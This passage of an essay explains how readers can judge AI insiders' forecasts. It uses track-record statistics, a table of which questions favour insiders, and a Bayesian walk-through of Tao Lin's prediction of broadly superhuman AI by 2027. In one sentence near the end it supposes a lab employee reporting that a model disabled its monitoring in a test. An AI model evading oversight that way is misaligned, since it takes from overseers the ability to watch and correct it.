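No named insider seems to have a public record anywhere near this long. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), an anonymous website that tracks predictions about AI, lists 22 for Leopold Aschenbrenner. *2025 in AI predictions* collects dated forecasts by named people, including Amodei, but has only a few from each person. Organisations' records aren't much longer. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions made between 2018 and 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

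| Resolved questions | Smallest advantage found 80% of the time | Chance of detecting an advantage of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.15 | 15% |
| 69 | 0.08 | 38% |
| 200 | 0.05 | 80% |

So 22 predictions with stated probabilities could expose a very bad forecaster, but they couldn't show that a good one is slightly better than an informed outsider. An insider who published a dozen forecasts a year would need about 17 years to reach 200. The questions must also be independent, because ten forecasts that all depend on how fast coding agents improve provide much less evidence than ten unrelated ones.

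Even a long track record on short-range questions may not help readers judge a forecaster's long-range predictions. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-run accuracy had almost no relation to their views of long-run risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

### Which questions favour insiders?

Without a long record, a reader can still ask whether the job gives the insider a real advantage on the question she is answering.

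| Question | Insider's likely advantage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| When will her company release its next model? | Large | She may know the planned date, although a safety problem can still delay it |
| What will the best benchmark score be next year? | Large if an unreleased model will set the record, otherwise small | She may have seen her own lab's results, but not its rivals' |
| How much will her company earn? | Large this quarter, smaller after that | She may see current sales and contracts, but not how customers will behave later |
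| How will AI affect jobs and economic growth? | Little or none | The answer depends on employers, customers and governments |
| When will AGI arrive? | Small, unless she knows of a method that changes the trend | Buck's estimated lead of 2.5 months is short compared with most AGI timelines |

An insider's advantage on benchmarks also depends on how accurate outsiders' forecasts already are. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. Where the public forecast was almost exactly right, private information could have improved it only slightly.

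Predictions about a company's own goals should be considered separately because its staff can influence the result. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). Its employees will know before anyone else whether the project is on schedule, but if OpenAI again judges its own success, outsiders will learn little about the system from an accurate forecast of the announcement.

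### A prediction from November 2026

Tao Lin, who works on safeguards for Anthropic's models, was interviewed by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, on 15 November 2026. People Matters' *Anthropic researcher warns superhuman AI could make humans permanently unemployable by 2027* quotes him as saying, "I have timelines of something like 1.3 years to getting broadly superhuman AI." By that he meant AI that matches or beats the best human experts in almost every field, and he then gave the date as the end of 2027. Lin said that this was his own forecast and not Anthropic's, but the headline of IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns Almost All Humans Will Become* (2026) begins with the company's name.

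A reader should first put the prediction in a form she could score. Lin's two dates don't quite match, since 1.3 years from the interview is early March 2028, and he didn't give a probability in that statement. People in AI often use "timeline" to mean the date by which they think something is 50% likely, so a reasonable interpretation is a 50% chance by 31 December 2027. Someone would still have to decide which fields count and who the best experts are.

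Next, she needs an estimate that doesn't depend on Lin. The median expert on Murphy and colleagues' panel gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 20% chance, which might mean about 5% by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, according to the Business Times opinion column *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). Neither milestone is exactly Lin's. If the reader averages 5% and 50%, giving the panel's estimate twice the weight, she gets 20%.

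Then she can look at what Lin's job adds. He had worked at Anthropic for about a year and a half, on automated alignment research, AI control (limiting the harm a misbehaving AI can do) and safeguards, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic研究员预测2027年底AI在几乎所有领域超越顶尖专家* (2026). He may well use models before the public can, but the work listed there doesn't include training the next one. If errors grow with the square root of time, a 2.5-month lead would reduce the typical error of a forecast for the end of 2027 by only about 10%.

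Lin probably owns shares in Anthropic, because staff must wait six months for their first shares and he has worked there much longer. The shares began trading four days after the interview and rose 17% above their initial price. But he also warned that people could lose control of AI, which doesn't obviously promote the company. His interests justify some caution, but not dismissing him. Nobody seems to have published a scored record of his forecasts.

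She now has to estimate $a$ and $b$. If broadly superhuman AI is coming by the end of 2027, she would very probably read such a prediction from someone at Anthropic, so $a$ might be 0.9. But she would often read one even if it isn't coming. Jacob Coxon had described colleagues there who expected the next year or two to be decisive, and journalists tend to report the boldest forecast they can find. If $b$ is 0.6, her probability rises from 20% to 27%.

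If she had picked Lin in advance and then asked him, she wouldn't have to allow for how journalists choose whom to quote. With a 0.6 probability that he would make this prediction if it were true and 0.3 if it were false, for example, his answer would raise her probability to 33%. To reach 56%, she would need a reason to think he would rarely make such a prediction if it were false, such as his having predicted a much later date for years.

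She should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's early November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tasks as a year earlier. The AI Futures Project cited this finding as its biggest new piece of evidence when it shortened its timeline by five months. Lin works at Anthropic, so he has probably seen the same acceleration. The reader's 20% already reflects some of this evidence through the AI Futures Project's forecast, so her final figure should be a little below 27%, perhaps 25%.

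A prediction is somewhat more credible when someone at another lab agrees with it. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He and Lin see different internal results, so their errors may be less correlated than those of two Anthropic employees. But Pachocki said only that this could happen, and AI might speed up research long before it beats the best experts at almost everything.

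Lin's prediction about jobs needs to be weighed separately, because working on safeguards gives him no clear advantage on this question. He expects nearly everyone to become permanently unemployable eventually, but thinks mass unemployment in 2027 is very unlikely because robots will take time to build and install. His own company's economists reported in March that unemployment had not risen systematically since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, although firms had hired fewer young people. UNIAN's *Доведеться жити на виплати* also cites a Forecasting Research Institute scenario in which rapid AI progress reduces the share of Americans in the labour force from 62% to 55% by 2050. That would be a large change, but far from the end of human employment. Lin could still be right about a later period, and readers can judge his argument about robots without knowing where he works.

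News reports also differ on his estimate of the danger. People Matters reports that he put the risk of human extinction at about 20%. According to UNIAN, the 20% was the chance that AI would remove people from decision-making altogether, and he thought extinction less likely. The number is worth checking against the interview before using it.

### Shouldn't the argument matter more than its author?

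When a reader can check every step of the argument for a prediction, she should judge only the argument and ignore who made the prediction. Anyone can multiply the growth rates in Aschenbrenner's essays, for example, and his time at OpenAI doesn't make the multiplication any more reliable.

Often, though, she can't check every step. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls the attempt to settle an expert dispute for oneself "extremely unpromising", because experts have a large advantage from their training. A non-expert may not know whether an argument's premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. If she tries to judge the argument on its merits alone, she may end up judging how convincing it sounds. Lab executives get a lot of practice at interviews, and Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of knowledge, since skilled debaters and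 well-coached witnesses give them too.

A reader can divide an insider's argument into the parts she can check and the parts she can't. Aschenbrenner's employer is irrelevant to the growth rates he cites, because she can check them herself. But he also quotes Amodei's guess that a shortage of training text would not stop progress. She can't check that, so Amodei's access, interests and record all matter.

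Goldman also suggests that when arguments are hard to follow, readers can watch how each side responds to the other. If one expert answers every objection and the other repeatedly can't, the first probably knows more. When titotal criticised the model behind *AI 2027*, its authors admitted that it had flaws, and Eli Lifland lengthened his median timeline by two years. A reader who couldn't follow the mathematics could still see that the critic had found real problems and that Lifland was willing to change his mind.

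Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are open to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgements under uncertainty aren't significantly more likely to be true. If so, an insider's bare opinion deserves almost no extra weight. That seems too strong for AI, since specialists did better than superforecasters on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament. But the specialists also underestimated progress, so even a reader who trusts expertise has good reason to ask for more than an opinion.

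### What if only insiders can see the danger?

Lab staff may see warning signs that nobody else can, such as a model's behaviour in an unpublished test. Readers who ignore insiders could therefore miss the most important warning.

A warning can justify action even if it changes a reader's belief only slightly. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $20 million if the warning is true. The precaution is worth taking if the probability that the warning is true is above 5%. Suppose a reader starts at 4% and hears the warning from someone like the executive, who would give it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. She should move to about 5.9%, which is enough to justify the precaution. If the precaution cost $5 million, she would need a probability above 25%, and the same warning would not be enough.

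Readers should also separate what an insider has seen from what she predicts. Goldman compares experts with eyewitnesses, whose credibility a listener can judge by asking whether they were present and could see clearly. An employee who says that a model disabled its monitoring in a test last Tuesday is a witness. Her job put her in a position to know, and her colleagues could contradict her if she were wrong. She is therefore unlikely to say it if it is false, so her report should change a reader's mind a lot.

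Working at a lab helps an employee less in forecasting humanity's future than in describing the lab's models. In September 2026, after Coxon resigned, CBS News put Evan Hubinger's estimate in a headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Hubinger is well placed to report how Anthropic's models behave in tests, but to estimate the probability of extinction, he also has to judge what future models will be like and how governments and companies will respond.

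Insiders can strengthen their warnings by publishing the evidence behind them. With his November warning, Pachocki released figures for the perplexity of successive OpenAI models, which measures how well they predict text (lower is better). According to Inc. Russia, the figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Ordinary perplexity can't fall below 1, so these figures must be on another scale, perhaps a logarithmic one. Models showed new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once the figure fell below 0.8, and a series of results on hard mathematical problems came at about 0.76. Pachocki expects the next wave of new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

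Outsiders can now compare later models with a trend that only OpenAI's staff could see before. Pachocki didn't say which abilities he expects, so nobody can fully score his forecast yet. He also acknowledged that labs train on different data, which makes their figures hard to compare, and that some methods, including training models to reason, improve abilities without changing perplexity. thezvi notes that OpenAI has asked other labs to publish their own figures. If the labs also named the abilities they expected at each level before training the next model, readers could check the warnings without trusting the people who gave them.
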